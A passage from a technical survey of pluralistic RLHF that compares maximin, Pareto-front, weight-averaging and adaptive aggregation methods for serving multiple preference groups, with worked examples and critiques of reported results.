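| | 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 |
| Mathematics | 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| | 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| | 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| | 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The review results fit the scarce-data explanation well, since the shared model helped at every minority share, and most when the minority was smallest. The mathematics results fit it less well. MaxMin-RLHF did better than the shared model for the minority at shares of 15% and 20%, and it scored higher at 1% than at 5% or 10%, although more data should have helped if scarcity were the main problem. The largest reported gain was at a minority share of 5%, where MaxMin-RLHF did unusually badly. There, the win rate against the policy trained on true scores rose from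 5% to 25%.

A third test used conversations with an assistant, in which the minority cared only about helpfulness and the majority mostly about harmlessness. The majority was the worse-off group. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. *SharedRep-RLHF* counts this as an improvement for the minority, but the result is worse by the maximin standard, which both methods adopt, because the lowest score fell.

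### Minimum reward and maximum entropy

*SharedRep-RLHF* also includes a lemma that the worst-off group is the one whose own optimal policy has the highest entropy, meaning that the policy spreads its probability most evenly over answers. This would make it possible to identify the group without evaluating any shared policy. The intuition is that a group with weak preferences has no answer it values highly, so its rewards stay low.

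The lemma fails because its proof drops the term $\beta \log Z_u$, which differs between groups. In the exact formula for $F_u$, a group's result depends on this term as well as on the distance from the group's own optimal policy. For example, let $\beta = 1$ and let the starting model choose equally between two answers. One group values both answers at 0, so its optimal policy chooses at random and has the highest possible entropy. A second group values them at −5 and −8, so its optimal policy picks the first answer 95% of the time. The lemma selects the first group, even though the second is worse off under every policy.

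The AAAI 2026 version of *SharedRep-RLHF* acknowledges that preference comparisons determine each group's reward only up to an additive constant, but argues that assuming linear rewards makes them comparable across groups. A linear formula gives each answer a definite reward, but that reward depends on where the features' zero point is set. Adding a fixed vector $v$ to every answer's features changes group $u$'s rewards by $\langle v, B w_u \rangle$. This amount can differ between groups, so it can change which group is worst off without changing any predicted choice.

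The paper uses the lemma to estimate how many comparisons maximin needs to find the worst-off group. The number is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the entropy gap between groups, so halving the gap requires 16 times as many. This estimate is also doubtful, because entropy doesn't reliably identify the worst-off group.

### Absolute utility or shortfall

Chakraborty and colleagues measure harm in two ways. Their theorem concerns how far a group's reward falls below what it would get under its best policy, but their algorithm raises the lowest absolute reward of any group. Which group counts as worst off can depend on the measure used.

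Suppose group 1 prefers the first of two answers, which its reward model scores 4 points higher, and group 2 prefers the second, which its reward model scores 1 point higher. A policy gives the first answer with probability $p$, and we ignore the penalty for drift. The value of $p$ that maximin selects then depends on which outcome counts as zero.

| Zero point for each group | Group 1's utility | Group 2's utility | Maximin choice of $p$ |
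|---|---|---|---|
| Its less preferred answer | $4p$ | $1-p$ | 20% |
| Both answers equally often | $4p-2$ | $0.5-p$ | 50% |
| Its preferred answer | $-4(1-p)$ | $-p$ | 80% |

The last row minimises the largest shortfall. The comparison data are the same in all three rows.

Measuring each group's shortfall from its best possible result removes this arbitrariness, because adding a constant to a group's rewards raises both its result and its best possible result by the same amount. It doesn't settle how to compare the scales of different groups' rewards. A lead of 4 means that group 1's members choose their preferred answer 98% of the time, and a lead of 1 means that group 2's do so 73% of the time. Group 2 may care less, or its members may care just as much but disagree among themselves or answer carelessly. Dividing each group's rewards by their range makes maximin choose 50% in every row,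 but this assumes that the groups have equally much at stake, which the developer would have to justify in some other way.

Minimising shortfall is also open to a moral objection, because it can put a better-off group first. Suppose a model writes one group's language so badly that no available policy gives the group more than 3, and it currently gets 2. Another group gets 8 and could get 10. The second group has the larger shortfall and so takes priority, although the first is much worse off. Rawls's argument supports helping the first group. Minimising shortfall makes more sense when a low score reflects a demanding standard or noisy data than when it reflects real deprivation, but a developer cannot distinguish these cases using reward scores alone. Measuring shortfall also requires the developer to train a separate policy for each group to find out how well that group could do.

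### Noisy and hostile groups

Training can't always help the group with the lowest utility. Suppose a cluster of annotators clicks at random. With enough data, their reward model gives every answer nearly the same score, so changing the policy barely changes their utility. If that score is below the other groups' utilities, MaxMin-RLHF selects this group at every step. The updates then contain no useful reward signal, only the penalty that pulls the policy back to the starting model, and the other groups lose whatever they had gained. With little data, the result may be worse because the policy follows chance patterns in the clicks.

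Group Robust Preference Optimization is vulnerable to the same problem. If one group's preference labels are random, like the federated client's coin-toss labels, its average loss on new data cannot fall below 0.69. If another group's loss is 0.4 and the step size is 0.01, the random group has nearly 19 times the other's weight after 1,000 steps. Naming the group in the prompt reduces the harm, since the policy can learn to treat the random group separately, but it still learns the other groups' preferences more slowly.

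In the film-review tests, an inaccurate reward model for the minority may have directed training away from the majority. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, MaxMin-RLHF left the majority with a score of 0.445, about half of the 0.848 that training on true scores achieved, while the minority reached nearly three quarters of what was possible for it. But the majority still scored only 0.523 when the minority supplied 20%, so scarce data can't be the whole explanation. Differences between the groups' reward scales could also have contributed.

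Minimising the largest shortfall protects against giving priority to groups with random preferences. The starting model is already optimal for a group that values all answers equally, so that group's shortfall is only the penalty for drifting from the starting model, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The group gets priority only if every other group's shortfall is smaller.

A hostile group, like the users in the earlier example who disliked respectful answers about a religious minority, is harder to handle because its preferences are consistent. Any civil policy leaves it with both a low absolute utility and a large shortfall, so it keeps its priority under either measure. The unfriendly annotators in the Tulu2-7B experiment are a mild example. Clustering adds to the risk because a few people who coordinate their answers could form their own group, which maximin would treat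 the same as a group of thousands.

Developers can limit a small group's influence by setting a minimum group size or by combining the worst-case and average objectives. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case training may be too conservative and describe a parameter that trades it off against average performance. In a simple version, the developer maximises $(1-\kappa)$ times the average utility plus $\kappa$ times the lowest. A group with share $s$ of the population then has a weight of at most $(1-\kappa)s + \kappa$. With $\kappa = 0.2$, a group that makes up 1% of the population can reach a weight of about 21% instead of 100%. The cap restricts a neglected minority as much as a hostile one, so the developer still has to look at what the group is asking for.

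## Training for Pareto-optimal models

Worst-case training produces one policy, and a single noisy or hostile group can determine which one. Other methods search for policies all along the Pareto front and leave the choice among them for later. Depending on the method, the user, the developer or an algorithm then makes that choice, or it is determined by a bargain made in advance.

### Searching without group labels

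*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where a developer doesn't know which annotators belong to the same group. Its method, Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), treats each comparison as a separate objective. A candidate reward model or policy passes a comparison if it ranks the preferred answer higher. POPL searches for candidates that no other candidate dominates across all the comparisons, which are expected to include each group's ideal model.

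The search relies on lexicase selection, a technique from evolutionary computing. To select one candidate, the algorithm does the following:

1. It puts all the comparisons in a random order.
2. It takes the first comparison and discards every candidate that fails it. If all of them fail, it skips the comparison.
3. It repeats this with the next comparison until one candidate remains or the comparisons run out, and then picks at random among any that are left.

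Suppose group 1 made comparisons 1 and 2 and group 2 made comparisons 3 and 4, but the algorithm doesn't know this. The four comparisons have 24 possible orders.

| Candidate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Orders that select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | pass | pass | fail | fail | 9 |
| X | fail | fail | pass | pass | 9 |
| Y | pass | fail | pass | fail | 6 |
| Z | fail | pass | fail | fail | 0 |

In the order 3, 1, 4, 2, comparison 3 leaves X and Y, and comparison 1 then leaves only Y. In the order 2, 3, 1, 4, comparison 2 leaves W and Z. Both fail comparison 3, so the algorithm skips it, and comparison 1 leaves only W. Z never wins because W passes every comparison that Z passes, and also comparison 1. W therefore remains as long as Z does, and comparison 1 eliminates Z if it is still there. The same argument rules out any dominated candidate. Every undominated candidate has some chance of winning,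 because if the comparisons it passes come first, it survives them all, and any other candidate left has the same results.

The algorithm repeats the selection until it has a new population, makes small random changes to each member and starts again. Selection can only choose from the current population. A candidate that passed comparisons 1, 2 and 3 would dominate both W and Y, but it can be selected only if the random changes produce it. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave open the question of when the procedure reaches the true front.

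La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues (2017) proved in *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* that lexicase selection returns only boundary points of the front. A selected candidate must have the best score on at least one case, as Ding, Pantridge and Spector (2023) explain in *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection*. If a developer applied the method directly to group utilities instead of pass-or-fail scores in the four-policy example, it would select A (10, 2) when group 1 came first and C (5, 5) when group 2 came first. It would never select the compromise B (7, 4), although B is also on the front.

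A common variant also keeps candidates whose scores fall within some tolerance of the best. With a tolerance of 3 for group 1 and 1 for group 2, B can win, but D (4, 4) can also win, even though both B and C dominate it. *On the Robustness of Lexicase Selection to Contradictory Objectives* (2024) reports that the variant failed to find Pareto-optimal solutions under some conditions where the standard method succeeded.

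Selection also depends on how much data each group supplies. If two groups disagree about everything and one supplies 80% of the comparisons, a comparison from that group comes first 80% of the time, so its candidates win about 80% of selections. The minority still keeps about a fifth of the population, whereas pooled training can leave it with almost nothing.

### Comparisons are not groups

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, with noiseless data, each group's ideal policy is undominated across the comparisons. The proof doesn't account for pairs that a group never judged. Suppose group 1 has compared only answers about cooking and group 2 only answers about politics. A model that agrees with every comparison dominates group 1's ideal model, even if group 1 would have disagreed with group 2 about politics. This could happen in practice because preference datasets often contain a single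 judgement per pair.

Noise causes the opposite problem. If one annotator clicks the wrong button, a candidate that passes only that comparison may be undominated, even though it serves every group badly.

In the tests, POPL learned without group labels, then used a few comparisons from each group to pick that group's model. In one test, two groups of equal size rated options numbered from 0 to 1. Both groups valued options below 0.8 at their number, but above 0.8 one group valued them at twice their number and the other at zero. With a selection sample 2% the size of the training set, POPL found a suitable reward function for each group, while B-REx, a Bayesian method, found one only for the group that preferred high numbers. In a small grid world, the groups preferred different doors to the same goal. POPL found policies for both groups, but none of the 500 models trained by an ordinary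 gradient method suited one of them. In simulated robot tasks, where one group wanted speed and the other gentle movement, POPL tended to find better specialists and a better compromise than the gradient method.

The language test used people's comparisons of answers for either helpfulness or harmlessness. POPL adjusted the last layer of a reward model based on Llama-2-7b. The jailbreak rate is the share of manipulative prompts for which the reward model scores the harmful answer higher. The cautious rows use a low quantile of an answer's possible rewards instead of the average. Categorical DPL is a version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional method, which predicts a range of rewards for each answer.

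| Method | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| POPL | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL, cautious | 15.0% | 65.7% |
| Categorical DPL | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

POPL made the reward model harder to fool but lowered helpfulness by about two points. Cautious categorical DPL narrowly dominates both versions of POPL, scoring better on both measures. Here the developer chose the point on the front by deciding between the average and a low quantile. None of these tests used demographic groups, so they don't show whether POPL can find groups whose members only roughly agree.

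### Weighted sums and the shape of the front

In multi-objective RLHF, the developer fits a reward model for each objective or group, trains a policy on a weighted sum of the rewards, and repeats the training with different weights. A user or developer then picks one of the trained policies.

As noted for federated learning, weighted sums can miss points on the front. On a graph with group 1's utility on the horizontal axis and group 2's on the vertical, policy A is at (10, 2) and policy C is at (5, 5). Suppose B serves group 2 slightly less well than before and sits at (7, 3.5). No policy dominates B, so it is on the front. But the straight line from A to C passes just above it, through (7, 3.8), so the front has a dent there. Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler in from the upper right until it touches a point, with the weights setting the ruler's slope. The ruler always touches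 A or C before it reaches B, so no choice of weights selects B.

Randomising removes this problem. A model that behaves like A 40% of the time and like C 60% of the time gives the groups 7 and 3.8 on average, which dominates the altered B. A developer who can randomise therefore doesn't need the points that weighted sums miss. In general, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum when policies can be mixed, as Critch and Russell (2017) state in *Servant of Many Masters*.

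As before, the right weights don't determine how to mix A and C. When group 1 has 37.5% of the weight, A, C and every mixture of them tie, and with a slightly higher or lower weight, either A or C alone is best.

The KL penalty smooths out these jumps, but only if it is strong enough. For example, two answers might be worth (10, 0) and (0, 10) to the two groups, with a starting model that gives each answer half the time. Raising group 1's weight from 50% to 55% gives the first answer a lead of 1 in the weighted reward. At $\beta = 1$, the first answer's probability rises to 73%. At $\beta = 0.1$, it rises above 99.9%, so a developer who tried only a few weights would miss nearly all the compromises.

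The timing of the randomisation also matters. In Critch (2017), *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the system draws one policy before acting and keeps it. Both groups have good prospects before the draw, but afterwards one of them is permanently left with the policy it finds unfavourable. Drawing again for each conversation gives both groups the average in practice, but makes the model less consistent.

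### Averaging the weights of finished models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one specialist per reward, all from the same starting model, and average the specialists' parameters, which avoids training a new model for every compromise between rewards. If $\theta_i$ are the parameters of specialist $i$, the mixed model has parameters $\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$, where the shares $\lambda_i$ add up to 1. The user chooses the shares after training, or the developer tries several on a small validation set. Two rewards require two training runs, and the mixed model takes no more compute to run than a single specialist.

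Averaging the parameters of two neural networks could easily produce nonsense, because outputs do not depend on parameters in a simple way. Rame and colleagues rely on an empirical regularity. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network stay close enough together that, for every reward $R_k$,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \;\ge\; \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

The right-hand side is what the developer would get by randomising between the specialists with probabilities $\lambda_i$. Where the inequality holds, the averaged model is at least as good as the random mixture on every reward, and it behaves consistently.

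In tests with LLaMA-7b, one reward measured how complete a summary was and the other how factual. Averaging the models from two training runs traced nearly the same front as multi-objective training, which used many runs with different reward weights. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for multi-objective training. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for averaging and 1.186 for multi-objective training.

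Some averaged image generators beat one of the specialists on both rewards, including the one that specialist was trained on, so the specialist was not on the front. In another test, with specialists for locating small, medium and large objects, averaging them equally did no better than the model before specialisation. Rame and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true front in such tasks, so they can only compare models that the same training procedure could have produced.

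Their theory covers users whose reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards, but not users who require a minimum level of one quality, such as someone who wants the shortest answer that is factual enough. The rewards in the tests represented qualities of an answer rather than groups of people. With fifty groups, a developer would still need fifty specialist models, some of them trained on very little data.

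### Mixing the probabilities of finished models

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, combine the specialists' output probabilities instead of their parameters. If $\pi_k$ is the specialist for objective $k$, the combined policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_k \pi_k(y \mid x)^{\lambda_k}.$$

Suppose one specialist gives three answers probabilities of 80%, 1% and 19%, and another gives them 1%, 80% and 19%. Choosing a specialist at random would produce the third answer 19% of the time. With equal shares, the formula gives the answers probabilities of 24%, 24% and 52%. It favours answers to which both specialists assign a reasonable probability, and makes an answer less likely if either specialist assigns it a very low one.

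The developer can set the shares in advance, in which case the formula gives the optimal policy for a weighted sum of adjusted rewards. Alternatively, an algorithm can choose the shares by maximin. The adjustment subtracts $\beta \log Z_k$ from each reward, the same term that appeared in the exact formula for the alignment gap. What remains of objective $k$ is

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k),$$

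which is how far the policy falls short of that objective's own best policy. The maximin version of MPO therefore minimises the largest shortfall rather than raising the lowest absolute reward, and its compromise still depends on the scale of each reward.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods using Qwen 2.5-7B and three objectives. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against the starting model, excluding ties, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges.

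| $\beta$ | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rewarded soup, equal shares | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.5 | Rewarded soup, equal shares | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |

MPO had the highest minimum both times. At $\beta = 0.1$, its win rate was 1.5 points higher than the soup's on helpfulness but about six points lower on harmlessness and two points lower on humour. At that setting, all three methods produced models that were less helpful than the starting model, and the equal-share soup did better than MaxMin-RLHF on every objective, so MaxMin-RLHF's training had not reached the Pareto front. The soup might have had a higher minimum if Wang and colleagues had tuned its shares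 as they tuned MPO's.

MPO avoids a round of reinforcement learning, but it must keep every specialist model in memory, and each new objective requires choosing the shares again. Like Rame and colleagues, Wang and colleagues tested their method on qualities of answers, and they leave unobserved preference groups to later work.

### When the parties hold different beliefs

The weighted sums discussed so far have fixed weights, which Harsanyi's theorem supports only if everyone assigns the same probabilities to what will happen. Critch examined the case where people assign different probabilities. He had in mind countries or companies that might share a powerful AI system, and he feared that they would race to build competing systems if sharing looked unattractive.

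Critch and Russell illustrate the result with a robot that divides a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

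A robot with fixed weights cannot follow this policy, because the colour changes nobody's utility. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must instead give person $j$ a weight proportional to

$$w_j \, P_j(\text{observations so far}),$$

where $w_j$ is the starting weight and $P_j$ is the probability that person $j$ assigned to what the robot has seen. With equal starting weights, a red cake gives Alice 0.9 and Bob 0.1. Handing Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and splitting it scores 20. The robot splits the cake only while neither person has more than two thirds of the weight. If Alice and Bob had been just 60% sure of their predictions, it would have split the cake whatever its colour.

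The weights carry over to later decisions. If Alice and Bob treat the colours of successive cakes as independent, two red cakes put the weights at 81 to 1, and a green cake then brings them back to 9 to 1. In this framework, the parties pick a point on the Pareto front when they negotiate the starting weights, and later events shift the priority between them. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, implemented a simple agent of this kind and observed the same shift in a small simulated environment.

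If half of all cakes are in fact red, the bet gives Alice and Bob each a whole cake half the time, which is worth 15 on average. Splitting would have given each of them 20. They agreed to the bet only because at least one of them was wrong about the odds. The Pareto criterion can therefore approve a policy that makes everyone worse off under the true probabilities when it is applied to people's expectations.

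Applied to user groups, the rule would also settle conflicts about taste in favour of whichever group predicts facts more accurately. A group with poor access to information would make worse predictions and lose influence over everything the model does, which is the opposite of giving priority to the worst-off. The rule also depends on people's beliefs, which ordinary comparison data don't record. A referee in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough, and thought that people often prefer a fair outcome to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else.

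### Choosing from a growing front

Finding the front requires no comparison of utilities across groups, but choosing a point on it usually does, even if the developer gives every group an equal share. The choice also gets harder with more groups, because dominance requires every group to agree. If each group ranked 100 candidate policies in an independent random order, on average about 5 would be undominated with two groups, 14 with three, 44 with five and 94 with ten. Real groups share many preferences, so the front grows more slowly, but with many groups the Pareto criterion may rule out few policies. A developer can respond by keeping a portfolio of policies, as Shapira, Xiong and Singh propose, or by giving each group its own model.

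Providing one model per group helps only where users can receive different answers, so it doesn't help with a summary for a whole committee or a rule for moderating a forum. Averaging specialist models reduces the computation required, and POPL suggests that a few comparisons may be enough to match a user with a model. But Rame and colleagues warn that personalised models may reinforce people's biases and narrow what they read, which could make public debate more polarised.

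Separate models can even leave every group worse off. Suppose two groups use AI systems to campaign against each other. With restrained models, each group has a utility of 5. A more aggressive model raises its own group's utility by 2 and lowers the other's by 3. Each group prefers the aggressive model whichever model the other uses, but if both use it, each ends up with 4. The pair of restrained models therefore Pareto-dominates the pair they chose. Rame and colleagues favour personalisation within limits, and in a case like this the limits have to apply to both groups.

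## Average, minimum and adaptive rules compared

Most training experiments have compared one new method with pooled or averaged training. To isolate the effect of the aggregation rule, researchers have to train the same model for the same groups several times, changing only the rule. The few experiments that do this mostly favour an adaptive rule, which gives extra weight to groups that have done badly so far. But some of their results are hard to explain by the rules alone.

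### From the minimum to the maximum

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed a formula that includes the average, the minimum and the maximum as special cases. If $N$ parties give an answer rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, the combined reward is

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big) & \alpha \neq 0,\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{N}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i & \alpha = 0. \end{cases}$$

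The result approaches the lowest reward as $\alpha$ falls towards minus infinity, and the highest reward as $\alpha$ rises towards infinity. For negative $\alpha$, the result exceeds the lowest reward by at most $\log N / |\alpha|$, which is 0.23 for ten groups and $\alpha = -10$.

The formula follows from six axioms. Four resemble requirements from the earlier discussion of leximin: monotonicity (a higher reward for one party raises the result), symmetry between the parties, continuity, and separability. With three or more parties, these four lead to a sum $\sum_i h(r_i)$, as before. The fifth, translation independence, requires that adding the same constant to everyone's reward not change the ranking, so $h$ has to be linear or exponential. The sixth is the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which moving reward from a better-off party to a worse-off one is desirable if it narrows the gap between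 them.

Only values of $\alpha$ at or below zero satisfy the Pigou-Dalton principle, so the principle excludes half of the range. At $\alpha = 1$, for example, the formula gives 2.43 for rewards of (3, 1) and 2 for rewards of (2, 2), so it favours the unequal pair. These axioms therefore do not support the maximum as a fair rule, though it is useful as a comparison in experiments.

Atkinson's family instead assumes that multiplying all utilities by a common factor leaves the ranking unchanged. Translation independence seems to suit Bradley-Terry scores better, since they have no natural zero, but it only covers adding the same constant to every group's utilities. At $\alpha = -1$, the formula selects C (5, 5) from the four example policies, but it selects B if the developer adds 4 to group 2's utilities alone. The unit also affects the selection, because doubling every reward has the same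 effect as doubling $\alpha$. With the original utilities, the formula selects A when $\alpha$ is above about −0.07, B between −0.48 and −0.07, and C below that.

During training, each party's influence on the update is proportional to $e^{\alpha r_i}$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\alpha = -1$ gives the worst-off party at most 2.7 times the influence of the best-off, so the rule stays close to plain averaging. To approximate maximin on that scale, a developer needs an $\alpha$ nearer to −10 or −20.

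### Countries as federated clients

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, treated countries as the clients in a federated system. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, on 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. One question was whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, too little or about the right amount.

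1. The model on the server either assigns a probability to each option or ranks the options. Its prompt asks what "a typical group" would choose and names no country.
2. Each country has a small predictor, PluralLLM, which sees a few of that country's survey results and estimates what share of its people would choose each option.
3. The country compares the model's answer with this estimate and returns a reward. Its survey data stay where they are.
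4. The server combines the countries' rewards for each question and updates the model with PPO.

Unlike clients in federated averaging, the countries train nothing during these rounds. They only score answers.

One of the ranking rewards gives credit for each option placed in exactly the right position. With four options, the first position is worth 0.4, the second 0.3, the third 0.2 and the last 0.1, so a random order scores 0.25 on average. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki call this a Borda reward, although it differs from the Borda score discussed earlier. They also trained with Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, and with a binary reward given only for a perfect match. The table shows Borda scores after training with each reward.

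| Training reward | Countries | Adaptive | Minimum | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Average | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| | Worst | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Kendall's tau | Average | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| | Worst | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Binary | Average | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Worst | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

In the Borda results, the paper's table shows that the adaptive rule scored 0.61 on average over countries. The worst-served country scored 0.45 under the adaptive rule and 0.47 under plain averaging, so the result supports the adaptive rule's average performance but not its protection of the worst-off. The paper's discussion instead gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's score for the worst-served country and calls it the highest of the four rules.

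The maximum rule, which trains for whichever country an answer already suits best, had a better worst-country score than the minimum rule with every one of these rewards, by between 0.01 and 0.03. If the rules had worked as intended and the countries wanted very different things, the minimum rule should have done better. Either the countries' rankings overlap so much that training for one also helps the others, or the differences are within the normal variation between training runs. We can't tell which, because the table gives single values without error margins.

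The rules were even closer when the model assigned probabilities. One measure was the Wasserstein distance, which grows with the amount of misplaced probability and how far it would have to move. After training on this measure, the adaptive, minimum and averaging rules all had an average distance of 0.05 and a worst distance of 0.06, while the maximum rule had 0.03 and 0.07. As printed, the Wasserstein reward falls as the fit improves, so taking the minimum would select the best-served country unless the code reverses the sign.

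### APPA's adaptive weights

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, corrected that definition by subtracting the distance from 1, and tested a sharper comparison on more models. Their method, Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment, keeps a running record $h_g$ of each group's rewards. After every round, the new record is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the group's latest average reward. The group's weight in the next round is

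$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{(1-h_k)/T}}, \qquad T = 0.1.$$

Suppose two groups have records of 0.9 and 0.6. The numerators are $e^1$ and $e^4$, so the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95. This is close to the minimum rule, although that rule would give the better-served group no weight at all. With records of 0.86 and 0.84, the weights are about 0.45 and 0.55, which is close to averaging. The method therefore moves between the two rules according to how far apart the groups' records are.

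A fixed $\alpha$ can have much the same effect. In Park and colleagues' formula, $\alpha = -10$ also gives a group at 0.6 about 20 times the influence of a group at 0.9. Srewa and colleagues write that no single fixed $\alpha$ can favour under-served groups in this way, but any negative value favours them. Their method differs in that its weights depend on how each group has fared over many questions and rounds rather than on one answer.

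The server then combines the rewards as

$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big).$$

Because the weights $\alpha_g$ are positive, this formula slightly favours unequal rewards within a single question. Two groups with equal records have weights of 0.5 each. The formula then gives 0.28 for rewards of (1, 0) and 0.25 for rewards of (0.5, 0.5), contrary to the Pigou-Dalton principle. With many groups, the weights are small and the formula behaves almost like an ordinary weighted average. In practice, the server also switches to plain averaging when the groups' rewards vary by less than about 10% of their mean.

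The experiments used Gemma-2-2B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B. The groups were countries in the Pew data and American demographic groups in OpinionQA, a set of US survey questions. The table shows Borda scores on the ranking task as pairs, with the average over groups first and the worst group's score second.

| Groups | Model | Before training | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
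|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Gemma | 0.461, 0.434 | 0.469, 0.359 | 0.475, 0.420 | 0.511, 0.461 |
| | Llama | 0.363, 0.351 | 0.526, 0.417 | 0.451, 0.431 | 0.536, 0.487 |
| | Qwen | 0.326, 0.277 | 0.416, 0.353 | 0.422, 0.409 | 0.442, 0.429 |
| US groups | Gemma | 0.383, 0.255 | 0.518, 0.309 | 0.500, 0.312 | 0.503, 0.315 |
| | Llama | 0.364, 0.231 | 0.475, 0.270 | 0.434, 0.294 | 0.499, 0.285 |
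| | Qwen | 0.334, 0.218 | 0.424, 0.210 | 0.428, 0.237 | 0.450, 0.230 |

Srewa and colleagues report that APPA improves the worst group's score by up to 28% over averaging. That figure matches Gemma's scores for the worst-served country, 0.461 with APPA and 0.359 with averaging. But that country scored 0.434 before any training, so APPA improved on the original model by only 6%. Most of the 28% comes from the harm averaging did to that country's score. The minimum rule also left the country below its starting score.

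APPA had the highest worst-group score in at least nine of the 12 combinations of model, survey and task. The minimum rule did better on the US rankings for Llama and Qwen. It also had a higher average than APPA, 0.823 against 0.780, when Qwen assigned probabilities for the US groups. Srewa and colleagues attribute this last result to the model's small size.

### A minimum per question or a minimum of averages

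The minimum rule may have performed poorly in these experiments partly because it differs from the one in MaxMin-RLHF. Srewa and colleagues take the lowest group reward for each question and train on that. MaxMin-RLHF first averages each group's rewards, then trains for the group with the lowest average.

| Policy | Rewards on prompt 1 | Rewards on prompt 2 | Average of the minimums | Minimum of the averages |
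|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Taking the minimum per question selects Q, because P disappoints some group on every question. Taking the minimum of the averages selects P, which gives each group 0.5 overall. P dominates Q in the groups' average rewards, so the per-question rule selects a dominated policy. The same problem arose earlier with coin tosses between answers, but here the policy isn't random.

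The worst-group scores in *APPA* are minimums of averages, but the minimum rule trains for the lowest group score on each question, so the evaluation measured a different quantity from the one it was trained for. Any rule that penalises inequality question by question has this mismatch to some degree. Even at $\alpha = -1$, Park and colleagues' formula gives P 0.38 on each prompt and Q 0.40. APPA largely avoids the mismatch because its weights come from records averaged over many questions. With equal records, it gives P 0.28 and Q 0.20. Some of APPA's lead over the minimum rule may come from this difference rather than from any benefit of giving softer priority to the worst-off. A fairer test would include a rule that trains for the group with the lowest average. The per-question minimum remains useful where one bad answer can do lasting harm, as in the earlier medical emergency example.

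### What small survey experiments can show

We can compare the results with what the rules should do in a simple case. Suppose that 80% of people in each of two countries agree with a statement, and 20% in a third do. The model must state one probability of agreement for all three countries. Each country's reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between that probability and the share of its people who agree.

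| Rule | Model's probability | Reward in the first two countries | Reward in the third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 80% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| APPA | about 58% | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Minimum | 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

These figures exclude the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Under APPA, the adaptive weights pull the model towards the third country's preferences until the rewards are nearly equal. The server then switches to plain averaging, which pulls the model back, so the model settles near the switching point.

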